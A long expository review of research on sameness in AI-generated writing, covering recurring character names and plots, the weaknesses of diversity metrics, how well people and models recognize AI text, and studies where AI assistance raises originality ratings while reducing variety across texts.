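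Xu and colleagues measured plot repetition more formally. Their opening example is a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man who is late for his train asks a policeman the way, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. GPT-4 continued the story 100 times, and no continuation resembled Kafka's. The policeman gave helpful directions in most of them. In 50, he told the man to take the second left, and in 16 he mentioned a bakery.

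Their uniqueness score, which they call the Sui Generis score, generalizes this example. It uses story segments of about 50 words and 20 continuations from each point, and GPT-4 judges whether a continuation repeats a segment's plot development. If p_ij is the share of continuations from point j that repeat segment i, the segment's score is

$$SG_i = -\,\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^j \log p_{ij}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^j}$$

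A plot development that appears in every continuation scores zero. With λ set to 0.9, repetitions count for more when the model had seen less of the story, because a turn it generates from the first paragraph is more of a default than one that the preceding page has set up. In one human story, neighbors find notes under their doors that read "DUCK!" The final twist, in which a woman holds a note that reads "Goose," scored 13.82, while a passage in which the neighbors wonder what is going on scored 3.00.

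Human stories scored much higher than AI stories on average. LLaMA-3's stories scored almost as low when GPT-4 wrote the continuations as when LLaMA-3 did, so the two models shared many plot patterns. However, Xu and colleagues compared human stories only with AI continuations, not with other human stories. The high human scores therefore show that models seldom write what a person wrote, but not how often people repeat one another.

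### Why a similarity score barely moves

A whole-text similarity score can miss a repeated name partly because the name makes up little of the text. Hamilton and Mimno's stories averaged 640 words, and those with a character named Elias used the name about six times, or less than 1% of the text. An embedding summarizes the whole story, so those six words have little influence on it.

The other is averaging over pairs. Even when 26.5% of stories contain "Elias," only about 7% of pairs share it. If sharing the name raised a pair's similarity by 0.1, a large increase for one word, the mean over all pairs would rise by only 0.007.

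The results in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* agree with this arithmetic. A slightly milder version of the placeholder method cut the chance of a shared name by more than 90%, to 0.5%. But the embedding scores barely changed. Mean similarity between stories fell by 0.013, compared with a similarity of about 0.27 for stories written to such prompts.

Metrics that count shared words have a further weakness. The common method TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives a word less weight the more texts in the collection use it, on the theory that a word found everywhere does little to distinguish any one text. In a collection of 2,000 stories, using the default formula of a popular software library, a name found in 26.5% of stories gets a weight of 2.3 per use, and a name found in only two stories gets 7.5. The similarity score multiplies the weights of a shared name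 in both texts, so the overused name adds about a tenth as much as the rare one.

Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, used this method to check 148,082 children's stories from five models for repetitiveness. They drew 2,000 stories at random, found a mean similarity of 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.09, and set the threshold for suspicious similarity two standard deviations above the mean, at 0.27. Each model's average was below the threshold, and the highest was 0.168, for GPT-4o mini without any instructions about character traits. They concluded that the stories were acceptably diverse.

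The models were almost certain to pass this test. The 2,000 baseline stories came from the same five models, so any repetition the models shared was already counted as normal. The threshold was also based on the spread of individual pairs but was compared with averages over many pairs, which vary much less. A model would have failed only if its typical pair of stories were as alike as the most similar pairs in the baseline. A girl named Lily appears in three of the five sample stories that Masoudian and colleagues print, each by a different model. Five stories can't establish a rate, but a parent reading them aloud might notice the repetition. The study was about gender bias, and the similarity test was a side check.

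Diversity metrics miss repeated plots for a different reason. The Ghanaian festival and the Norwegian one involve different people, places and objects, so the two stories share little vocabulary even though the same thing happens in both. Xu and colleagues had four people judge whether the plot segments in 20 pairs matched. These judgments had a correlation of 0.50 with embedding similarity, 0.23 with a measure of shared word sequences, and 0.85 with GPT-4's answers to the same question. Length limits can also cause a model to miss a story's ending. Rettberg and Wigers's emotion classifier could read only 300 to 400 words, so they gave it 50-word summaries of their stories. Many small embedding models have similar limits and ignore any text beyond them.

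A metric designed for plots can also miss repetition. Xu and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to ignore character names, specific objects and dates when it compared plot segments. This is sensible for measuring plot, but a thousand stories about a man named Elias could still get high scores if he did something different in each.

### What editors, players and users have reported

The findings above are software counts, except for Rettberg's reading. Reports from people who noticed repetition on their own are less systematic, and most come from people who generate stories rather than only read them.

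The journalist Max Read collected several comments about repeated names in his newsletter *Read Max* in 2025. One Reddit user wrote that with any model "always the same names come up like Elara or Whispering Woods." Another asked why Dr. Aris Thorne was everywhere. Read found 62 books on Amazon credited to Elara Voss, a name he could not find before 2023. He expected the next generation of models to drop it. In April 2026, "Elara" still appeared in 13.1% of Hamilton and Mimno's stories.

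Two people noticed repeated names and then collected data on them. In the blog post *AI Names*, Voss describes asking Claude for character names a few times and seeing Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen "over and over." Voss then asked 100 times for the name of a spaceship pilot, and 31 of the answers were Kira Voss. According to 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (2026), the software engineer Daniel May spotted Elias Thorne before Hamilton and Mimno published their study. May also found that there were no Google searches for the name until late 2025 and that they spiked in early 2026. Some of the searchers had presumably seen the name in a story or video and wondered about it, but search data can't show why people searched.

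In the 2026 interactive fiction forum thread *Beneath the Exhibition and "Elara Voss"*, a member saw the name Elara Voss in a review of a game, recognized it as a common AI name, and cited an article on the subject. The game came from a competition that allowed AI for brainstorming but not for writing text. Another member, who had played part of the game, saw no other sign of AI in the writing and thought the name was either a brainstorming suggestion or a joke. The name alone raised the question of AI use, but only for a reader who already associated it with AI.

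Editors read far more submissions than ordinary readers do. Sheila Williams, the only person who evaluates submissions to the science fiction magazine Asimov's, received 1,088 stories in February 2023, compared with about 700 in a normal month. In the Asimov's editorial *ChatGPT and Me* (2024), Williams reports seeing hundreds or possibly thousands of AI submissions, with "absolutely no sign of originality or creativity." Williams's complaint is that each story was bad, with hardly any plot and no character development. The editorial describes the models of 2023 and doesn't mention recurring names or storylines, although people often have this kind of testimony in mind when they say that editors notice AI sameness.

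No controlled study appears to have shown that readers notice repeated names or plots without prompting. The closest is a small blind test in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. Three annotators, one of them an author of the study, compared 44 pairs of stories and chose the one with more natural names. They preferred the stories with diversified names in 6 of the 8 decided comparisons with ordinary output, which is consistent with chance (p = 0.29). On creativity, they favored the ordinary output in 7 of 10 decided comparisons, also consistent with chance. The annotators judged naturalness, and a name like "Elara" can seem natural in any one story even if it recurs across many. A direct test would have people read a dozen stories for pleasure and then say what, if anything, they noticed.

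### Do bare prompts exaggerate the repetition?

Few people who want a story type only "Write a story." When a prompt gives no names, place or premise, the model fills them all in with its defaults, so the counts could describe a situation that readers seldom encounter.

There is some evidence for this in Hamilton and Mimno's data. About three-quarters of the stories in Olmo's post-training data come from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and only 2.6% of those WildChat stories contained any of the eleven words. Their main topics included Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, which suggests that many users had specified their characters. The comparison with 88.3% is loose because the WildChat stories came from different, older models, but the gap is large.

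Small changes to a prompt's wording can also affect the stories. Rettberg and Wigers included the odd word "potential" because without it the model had often summarized existing novels or, in later tests, written in the language of each country. They defend the minimal prompt as a way to see the model's default idea of a story, but accept that a person who develops a story in conversation with a model can get something far more interesting.

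More detailed prompts do not remove the repetition, though. Every story in the main experiment of *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* had to include five given images in a fixed order, and each model's favorite name still went to more than a fifth of its characters on average. Removing the images raised the mean similarity between stories from 0.271 to 0.312 and the rate of near-duplicates from 38% to 71%. Xu and colleagues used premises written by Reddit users and still found a wide gap between human and AI stories. Across 20 wordings of the instructions, the scores had a standard deviation of only 1.1, compared with a gap of more than 6 points between human and LLaMA-3 stories. The premise made more difference, and premises that led to predictable AI stories tended to lead to predictable human ones too.

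Hamilton and Mimno mention seeing similar behavior with more complex prompts and larger models, but they give no figures. The 88.3% is therefore best read as the rate when prompts give little detail. The rate is probably much lower for stories written to a detailed request, and nobody has yet measured it for the AI fiction that people read.

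## Recognizing the style of AI assistants

A reader who sees the name Elara Voss and suspects AI is comparing the text with many others they remember. Most guesses about authorship work this way, whether the clue is a name, a frequently used word or a way of ending a paragraph. Readers who guess reliably have therefore learned patterns that recur across texts, even though they judge one text at a time.

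Readers may need only a small regularity to recognize AI writing. Suppose a certain phrase appears in 40% of AI articles and 2% of human ones. A reader who starts out undecided and then sees the phrase should be about 95% sure that AI wrote the article, because the phrase is twenty times as common in AI articles. Three independent clues that are each only three times as common in AI text would together justify about the same confidence. The AI articles could still differ from one another in subject, argument and nearly all their wording.

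A wrong guess is harder to interpret. The reader may not have read enough AI text to remember a pattern, or may have noticed a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

### Readers who write with AI

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to read short nonfiction articles and say whether a person or an AI model wrote each one. Half of the articles came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each of these, a model wrote an article with the same title, subtitle and approximate length, so readers could not use the topic to tell them apart.

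Four of the freelancers never used AI, or never used it for writing. In a first batch of 60 articles, they labeled 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI, which is close to guessing. Their confidence still averaged 4.03 on a five-point scale. Five others regularly used AI for work such as editing and copywriting. Without any training or feedback, they caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones.

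These five went on to judge 300 articles in all. Their majority vote was wrong on only one, an AI article that most of them labeled human. The table shows the percentage of AI articles that each reader caught in each batch.

| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 90 |
| 2 | 97 | 80 | 87 | 90 | 87 |
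| 3 | 87 | 100 | 93 | 17 | 0 |
| 4 | 90 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| Majority vote | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |

The vote's accuracy overstates how well one person can recognize AI text. Reader 3 took contractions and slang as signs of a human author and missed nearly all the text by o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study. Five people are also too few to show how common the skill is, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of them because they resembled the best performer in a pilot.

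The Claude column suggests that different companies' models shared much of their style. Three readers who had never used Claude still caught at least 97% of its articles, so most of what they had learned from ChatGPT evidently applied to a competitor's model too. Reader 2, who had also never used Claude and relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses, caught fewer of its articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones.

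For the last batch, Russell and colleagues collected the readers' clues into a guidebook and told o1-pro to write articles that readers using it would not detect. By majority vote, the readers still identified all 30 as AI-written. They became less certain, giving the lowest confidence score to 15% of these articles, and those who guessed correctly mentioned vocabulary less often (42% of explanations, down from 57%). But they found other clues, such as how often the people in the articles had titles like "Dr." or "Prof."

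### What gave the articles away

Readers had to explain every judgment. They cited vocabulary in 53.1% of the explanations, typically pointing to words like "vibrant," "crucial" and "testament." They cited sentence structure in 35.9%, especially the "not only … but also" construction and the habit of listing exactly three things. Between a fifth and a quarter of the explanations mentioned each of three other features: flawless grammar, a lack of surprise or humor, and quotations in which every expert spoke the same way. Readers also recognized vague, optimistic conclusions.

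Most of these clues are weak evidence in any one article. People write "crucial" too, and when readers mistook a human article for AI writing, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, usually because the author had used a typical AI word. The clues work because they recur across AI articles. The complaint about quotations is the closest to a direct observation of homogenization, because the reader is comparing several supposed speakers within one text.

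The readers also missed regularities. Only one of the five noticed the repeated names, although 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles contained an Emily or a Sarah. The other four identified most of the articles as AI-generated without mentioning the names. Recognizing AI text therefore shows that a reader has noticed some shared features, but not how many.

The freelancers without experience of AI writing looked for the wrong things. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI and expected human authors to make fewer grammatical errors than AI, when they make more. They also attributed neutral prose to AI, which led them to mislabel many human articles as AI-generated.

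### Chance-level results on older models

Most people perform like those four freelancers. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites six experiments with 4,600 participants on self-presentations, texts in which people introduce themselves to strangers. Participants distinguished human texts from AI ones 50% to 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The experiments were published in 2023 and used models older than ChatGPT.

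Dibia also cites a poetry experiment in which readers did slightly worse than chance, at 46.6%, at telling AI poems from human ones. More than 1,600 participants each read five poems by a famous poet, such as Shakespeare or Sylvia Plath, and five that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote in the same poet's style. Few of them read poetry often. In a second experiment, readers rated the AI poems higher for rhythm, beauty and overall quality.

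Over more than 16,000 judgments, the readers' accuracy of 46.6% is reliably below chance, so they were not simply guessing. They perceived a slight difference between the AI and human poems but tended to label it backwards. The experimenters' explanation is that people found the AI poems easier to understand, expected AI to write worse poems, and concluded that a poem they enjoyed must be human.

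The AI poems were also obviously regular. Every line rhymed in 89% of them, compared with 40% of the human poems. There was weak evidence that readers took full rhyme as a sign of a human poet. They had probably seen too little AI poetry to connect the rhyming with AI.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) reached a similar result for news in *Can Humans Tell?*, with 1,054 participants and six models no newer than GPT-4o. Participants rated how likely it was that a person or a machine had written each item, and their average ratings for the two kinds of text did not differ significantly. However, about 98% of the items were by AI, so only around 50 of the 2,318 judgments can have been about human text, too few to support the paper's conclusion that people cannot tell. In a secondary result, participants who considered themselves familiar with fake news guessed more accurately, with a correlation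 of 0.35, which fits with the freelancers' performance.

### Results on 2026 models

Readers have had several years to get used to AI text, but models have changed too. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants judged whether posts were written by people or altered by one of two models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They were right in 49.1% of 856 judgments, wrong in 37.7% and unsure in the rest.

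Participants had some ability to recognize AI involvement, even though their overall accuracy of 49.1% was close to chance. They labeled 43.0% of the AI-altered posts as AI and, based on the reported counts, about 22% of the human posts, so they were roughly twice as likely to suspect AI when it had been involved. Their default assumption that a person had written each post lowered their overall accuracy because about three-quarters of the posts were AI-altered.

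Participants also detected AI writing more often when the model had contributed more to the post. They identified 38.7% of posts that a model had only refined and 48.6% of those to which it had added an idea. Telling the models not to sound like AI did not make their posts harder to detect. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the posts written under that instruction were among the most often detected, at 52.6%.

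The second experiment used much longer texts, of about 8,000 words each. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, had 15 avid readers compare two English translations of the opening of a recent novel, one by a professional translator and one by a system of AI agents running GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each reader did this for two books. Even after finishing both versions, readers identified the AI translation in only 17 of 30 cases.

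These readers did perceive a difference between the versions. In passage-by-passage comparisons, they preferred the human translation 522 times out of 772. They also marked about 101 words per thousand as poor in the AI translations, compared with 43 in the human ones. But they had trouble telling which version was the human one. In 28 of the 30 comparisons, they assumed the version they preferred was human. All 17 correct answers came from readers who preferred the human translation, and all 11 readers who preferred the AI translation guessed wrong. The poetry readers seem to have made the same inference.

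Some readers relied on popular beliefs about AI text. One preferred the human translation but attributed it to AI because of its em dashes, and others thought that AI avoids swearing. Ferstler and colleagues found that such "folk theories" were no more accurate than chance. Odd formatting and overly literal phrasing were better clues.

A translation also gives AI little room for its usual repetition, because the novelist has already chosen the plot, setting and names. Ferstler and colleagues selected people for how much fiction they read, rather than how much they write with AI, so their result doesn't show whether frequent users of AI still have the advantage they had with 2024 models.

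### A style that changes

Those frequent users may need to learn new clues. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) studied nine large models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Kimi, in conversations, coding sessions and student essays. Compared with human writing, all nine used more rare word combinations and more often paired a lifeless subject with a verb that normally needs a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." In conversation, most also stacked nouns, as in "horror movie soundtrack generator," and left out optional words such as "that."

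The human comparison texts were imperfect because film subtitles stood in for conversation. Clark and colleagues therefore translated each AI sentence into Japanese and back, which reworded it while roughly keeping its content. The rare combinations and odd verbs became less common, so the models had used them where plainer wording could express the same thing. Machine translation tends to make unusual phrasing in any text more ordinary, but the output of the older Llama models changed little, so translation alone doesn't explain the result.

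Clark and colleagues suspect the cause is training on mathematics and code, which rewards correct answers more than clear ones and favors brevity. When they trained a model with a penalty for length, it began to use shorter constructions more often, including some the training had not covered. If they are right, the house style comes from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks as well as from preference tuning.

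The style also varies between companies and between versions. Claude Opus 5.5 had lower values on these features than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons. A reader who learned in 2024 to look for "testament" and "crucial" may not recognize text from a model that writes "calendar it."

### Accusations in book reviews

Book reviews can show how often readers voice a suspicion of AI authorship without being asked. Dibia collected 863 critical (one- to three-star) Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books in early 2026 and had GPT-5.2 score how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. Dibia also scored 50 reviews blind and agreed with the model on all but one. By this measure, 38 reviews, or 4.4%, voiced suspicion. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI and below 6% in each of the other seven categories, which ranged from computer security to gardening.

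The 35.1% is 13 of 37 reviews, and all 13 are about three titles. The figure has at least three possible explanations. These books may contain more AI text, which Dibia could not measure. Their readers probably use AI more than most people do and, like the five successful freelancers, may recognize its style. Or disappointed readers may think of AI simply because the book is about ChatGPT.

Dibia distinguishes two kinds of suspicion. Corroborated suspicion comes from several reviewers of the same book who point to specific evidence, such as an author who doesn't seem to exist or a gardening guide with pictures of the wrong plants. Ambient suspicion comes from single reviewers who find a book generic or repetitive and call it AI-generated. Two accusations were certainly false, because the books dated from 2018 and 2019. One reviewer wrote that a 2019 book "read like copied from ChatGPT."

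Some of these accusations are general complaints about formulaic writing. Of the 36 reviews that Dibia could classify by their main evidence, eight cited the prose style, seven cited shallow content and seven gave no evidence. Suspicious reviewers also complained about shallow content more than other critical reviewers did, by nearly one standard deviation. In computer security, all six accusations were against study guides for certification exams, four of them against a single guide. Such guides follow the published exam objectives, so they tend to resemble one another whoever writes them.

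The reviews are poor evidence about who wrote any particular book, but they suggest what people associate with AI. A reviewer who calls a dull human book AI-generated thinks of AI writing as generic and repetitive. The reviews can't show whether that idea comes from experience of AI text or from its reputation. The 4.4% figure is also not an estimate of how many readers have such suspicions, since Dibia sampled the critical reviews that Amazon displayed most prominently.

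### Models that recognize the company behind a text

Language models are now much better than most people at recognizing the style of AI assistants. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, generated stories, news articles and op-eds with 34 models from 11 companies. They then gave five models one text at a time and asked which AI had written it, without offering a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon did so for about 98%.

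The detectors did far worse on texts from the other eight companies, where Fable 5.2 was right 35% of the time and the rest 20% or less. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Desai and colleagues connect this with Anthropic's reports that Moonshot had trained models on Claude's output, since such training would pass on some of Claude's style. The detectors also rarely identified the exact model version. Fable 5.2 did so for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

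The detectors described each company's style in similar terms. They said GPT hedges its claims and favors aphorisms, Claude ends quietly and puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini uses many adjectives and mixes curly and straight quotation marks. Someone reading for content could easily overlook the punctuation.

Distinct company styles are compatible with homogenization and fit Qiu and colleagues' finding that models grew less alike while each repeated itself more. If a company's models could be identified from every text they wrote, their style would be very consistent.

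These results also help explain the chance-level scores. If a model can identify AI text almost perfectly, the text contains a regularity that readers who can't identify it have failed to notice or interpret. In one test, Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents. However, these texts differ from those in the reader studies, and light editing makes the task harder for models too. When a person supplied the ideas and AI wrote or polished the prose, Fable 5.2's accuracy about the prose fell to 81%.

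The regularity extends beyond wording. Desai and colleagues also tested detectors on stories that people had written in their own words from an AI model's ideas. Fable 5.2 recognized the ideas as AI's in 98% of these stories, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. The clues the detectors cited included explicitly stated themes and morals. A person might learn to notice these too, but models have been exposed to far more AI text. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI produced 31% of the filtered web text collected in August 2026, the kind of text newer models train on.

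### Rising AI vocabulary, unchanged diversity scores

A style can be recognizable without lowering standard diversity scores. *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) compares about 33,000 online news articles from 2018 with about 29,000 from 2024, roughly 9.4 million words per set after removing common words like "the." It counts "style words" such as "delve," whose use rose abruptly in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT appeared. The share of style words rose from 0.230% to 0.347%, while random halves of the same year's articles differed by only 0.016 percentage points.

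They expected lexical diversity to have fallen, but none of their three metrics dropped. The moving-average type-token ratio, which is the average proportion of distinct words across every 50-word stretch of a text, went from 0.880 to 0.881, no more than the difference between halves of the same year's articles. A second metric was also flat, and the third rose, which would mean more variety.

All three metrics measure variety within a single text. Using "delve" once adds a distinct word to an article, so the article's score stays the same or improves. If a thousand other articles also use "delve" once, none of their scores reflects the repetition. Fitterer and colleagues themselves doubt that such metrics can detect homogenization in large collections, and suggest tracking the frequency of individual words instead.

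By their figures, the average article contained about 0.7 style words in 2018 and 1.1 in 2024. Readers wouldn't notice that increase in a single article, though someone who reads dozens a week might come to feel that a few words are everywhere. The increase also doesn't show how much of the 2024 news AI wrote, because journalists may have picked up the words from AI text or from one another.

The unusual word combinations that Clark and colleagues found could raise some diversity scores, since a metric that counts distinct word sequences counts each rare pair as new. Clark and colleagues found that the Think version of Olmo used these combinations about as heavily as the largest models did, which may partly explain why its fiction scored higher on distinct sequences while converging in meaning.

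Lexical diversity scores can fall when AI has edited every text. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from research papers on language technology, using prompts that researchers said they used themselves. The edited passages had longer words and lower lexical diversity than the originals. In published papers from the same field, "utilize" gained on "use" and "comprehensive" on "good" after ChatGPT's release. Fitterer and colleagues' news articles were probably mostly human-written, so any similar loss of diversity would have been diluted.

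Miletić and Falk then asked 20 researchers in the field to compare original passages with their edited versions. Overall, the researchers rated the AI-edited versions as clearer and more exciting, even though many expressed negative attitudes toward AI in their comments.

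## Experiments in which originality ratings rise while variety falls

The best-known example is the fiction experiment in Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), in which readers preferred the AI-assisted stories, which varied less from one another.

### Eight-sentence adventure stories

Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure on the open seas, in a jungle or on another planet. About a third worked alone. The others could ask GPT-4 for three-sentence story ideas, which they could read but not paste. One group could request a single idea and another up to five. Of those with access, 88% asked for at least one.

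Another 600 people rated the stories. Each read six, two on each topic, one at a time, without knowing that some writers had used AI. They rated how novel, original and rare each story was on a scale from 1 to 9. The novelty index is the average of these three ratings. The usefulness index averages their answers to three questions about whether the story suited its audience and could become a published book.

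The similarity scores came from an embedding model. For each story, Doshi and Hauser averaged the embeddings of all the other stories written under the same condition and computed

$$s_i = 100\cdot\cos(e_i,\ \bar{e}_{-i})$$

where e_i is the story's own embedding and ē₋ᵢ is the average of the others. A story typical of its group scores close to 100. The table shows how the two groups with AI access differed from the unaided writers.

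| Measure | Scale | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty index | 1–9 | +0.21 | +0.31 |
| Usefulness index | 1–9 | +0.19 | +0.45 |
| Enjoyable | 1–9 | +0.22 | +0.38 |
| Has a surprising twist | 1–9 | +0.38 | +0.47 |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | 0–100 | +0.87 | +0.72 |

Access to up to five AI ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1%, from about 3.84 to 4.15. AI access also raised average similarity by less than one point, from 89.96 for the unaided stories. The unaided stories' similarity scores spanned only 8.1 points, and the reported standard errors imply that the increase was about half a standard deviation.

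An evaluator had no way to see that increase. Each similarity score compares a story with nearly a hundred others from the same condition, while an evaluator read only six stories, on average two from each condition, without knowing which were which. Even a more favorable selection of stories would have shown little difference, because a similarity of 90 to the group average corresponds to roughly 0.81 between two typical stories, and AI access raised this to about 0.83 at most. The evaluators also weren't asked whether the stories resembled one another.

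One of the three novelty questions, about how rare the story is, does concern other stories. But evaluators answered the three questions so consistently (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, was 0.92) that they seem to have given one general impression three times. They had to judge rarity against stories they remembered, and few of them are likely to have read many eight-sentence stories inspired by GPT-4.

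The experiment therefore shows that originality ratings can rise while variety falls. It doesn't show that readers would still give the higher ratings after reading all hundred stories.

### Chains of writers

The gap is much wider when AI does all the writing. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed each story through a chain of six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. In some chains a different person carried out each stage, and in others a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, did. Both kinds of chain used the same four prompts from r/WritingPrompts, with six chains planned for each prompt.

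On a seven-point scale, 227 raters gave the all-AI stories an average of 5.10 for creativity and the all-human stories 4.35. Li and colleagues measured diversity as one minus a story's average embedding similarity to other chains' stories on the same prompt. Diversity was 0.19 for the AI stories and 0.53 for the human ones. On a prompt about a conscious AI, the stories from two AI chains were both about a researcher who treats the AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. One human chain's story was about an AI's first experience of consciousness, and another's was about scientists who feared that an AI would wake.

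These raters had little more chance to notice repetition than Doshi and Hauser's. Each read eight stories from different chains, drawn from six experimental conditions. Only about one rater in six would have read two all-AI stories on the same prompt.

Raters may also have found stories more creative when they fit the prompt better. Li and colleagues give an example in which a human draft strayed from its prompt and described a young man asleep on a bench. The next writer reinterpreted the scene as an AI waking up, and the story's average creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75 while its rating for fitting the prompt rose from 4 to 5.75. One story is weak evidence, but if raters do favor stories that stay close to the prompt, the highly rated stories written for the same prompt will resemble one another.

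The figure of 0.53 for the human stories may be slightly too high. Li and colleagues removed 40 of the 467 stories they had collected, mainly to exclude text that participants had not written themselves. The removed stories included several near-identical ones about a dragon and a world without pain, which they suspected came from an outside source. The suspicion is reasonable. Removing repeated stories also makes the human set more varied, but not by enough to account for a gap of 0.34.

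### Admissions essays before and after ChatGPT

Neither experiment involved writing that mattered much to the writer. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, studied personal statements, the essays in which applicants to American universities describe themselves. They compared essays by 372,793 applicants to four universities, some written before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and some after.

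Moon and colleagues measured diversity at three levels: the variety of words in an essay, the variety of ideas among its sentences, and how distinct the whole essay was from other applicants' essays. After ChatGPT's release, the words became more varied, but the ideas within essays became less varied and the essays became less distinct from one another. They call this split "semantic disjunction." The first two measures describe variety within a single essay, and only the third describes diversity across a set of essays.

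A comparison between years can't show which applicants used AI, and applicants may have changed for other reasons, so Moon and colleagues also ran three controlled experiments. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, participants uploaded admissions essays they had written before 2022 and then used AI either to revise them or to generate new ones. In both cases the words became more varied and the ideas less varied, but the revised essays differed more from one another than the new ones did.

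This work has circulated under several titles, so its versions could be mistaken for independent findings. The first version, *Impersonal Statements*, covered 83,160 applicants, and its abstract dealt only with diversity. The second version of *Impersonal Statements* used over 160,000 essays and added a controlled experiment and checks that ruled out earlier trends and the pandemic as explanations. A later version, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, covered all 372,793 applicants and analyzed how creative the essays seemed. Expanding from one university sample to four strengthens the result, but all the evidence comes from one research team and one measurement method.

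Raters judged the essays written after ChatGPT's release to be more creative. To explain why, the team used a mediation analysis, which divides a total effect among the paths that might produce it. They found that more varied words raised the ratings, while more conventional ideas lowered them.

Some invented numbers show how the two paths combine. Suppose that word variety rose by 0.5 standard deviations after ChatGPT's release and that each standard deviation adds 0.4 points to a rating, for a gain of 0.20 points. Suppose also that the distinctness of ideas fell by 0.3 standard deviations and that each is worth 0.2 points, for a loss of 0.06. The rating rises by 0.14 points overall, even though raters mark down conventional ideas, because word variety changes more and counts for more.

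The calculation assumes that word variety itself moved the ratings, which is hard to check. AI also corrects grammar and smooths transitions, and essays with richer vocabulary are likely to have gained these improvements too. If raters were responding to general polish, some of the effect attributed to vocabulary would actually come from that polish.

### Raters who considered many essays together

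Moon and colleagues report that word variety still outweighed the loss of distinct ideas when human and AI raters considered many essays together. This is the most important evidence in this section that readers miss homogenization, because these raters had at least some opportunity to notice it. The evaluators of the eight-sentence stories saw only six stories, which are too few to show a pattern.

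According to To Vima, word variety predicted experts' ratings of essay creativity better than deeper measures of ideas did. The researchers then trained an AI evaluator on those ratings and gave it more and more reference essays for comparison, but vocabulary continued to dominate its scores. This is weak evidence about how human readers would respond to the same essays, because a model trained to reproduce the experts' ratings learns their preference for varied wording, and extra reference essays would not necessarily remove that preference.

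There are also general reasons to distrust AI judges of creativity. Moon told The Hoya, Georgetown University's student newspaper, that GPT models tend to prefer their own writing to that of people or other models. That bias would favor the later essays. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.159 between the scores of AI judges and human reviewers, and reported that the AI judges sometimes gave contradictory verdicts on the same solution when it was phrased differently. Those judges had no training on expert ratings, so Moon's evaluator may well be better, but sensitivity to phrasing is the weakness that matters here.

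The human raters are harder to discount. But they were asked how creative the essays were, not how similar, and they could answer without comparing the essays' ideas. D K and Hatzel's annotators saw the resemblance among AI stories when they were told to look for shared themes and events. The two results are compatible if readers can see homogenization but don't usually look for it.

### Varied wording as a sign of original ideas

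Readers have some reason to rely on vocabulary, because Moon and colleagues found that word variety and variety of ideas tend to go together in human writing. A person with an unusual thought often needs unusual words to express it. Winthrop, in *What 370,000 College Essays Tell Us About A.I.’s Effects on Creativity*, gives the example of a student who writes that seeing a kite fly will always remind her of learning to swim. She combined those words because she had connected two experiences of her own. A reader who took such combinations as a sign of original thinking would usually have been right.

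Moon and colleagues found that the positive association between variety of words and variety of ideas was weaker or even reversed in AI writing. Language models can produce varied vocabulary on any subject, whether or not the idea is new. If the correlation were 0.5 in human essays, an essay one standard deviation above average in word variety would be expected to be half a standard deviation above average in variety of ideas. If the correlation fell to zero in AI essays, word variety would no longer predict variety of ideas, but a reader who had not adjusted would still give the essay credit for varied ideas.

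Lexical diversity was never a perfect sign of an applicant's own writing ability. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which higher-income applicants wrote essays with greater lexical diversity, partly because they had more access to writing help. Some of the vocabulary that impressed admissions readers before 2022 presumably came from tutors and paid editors.

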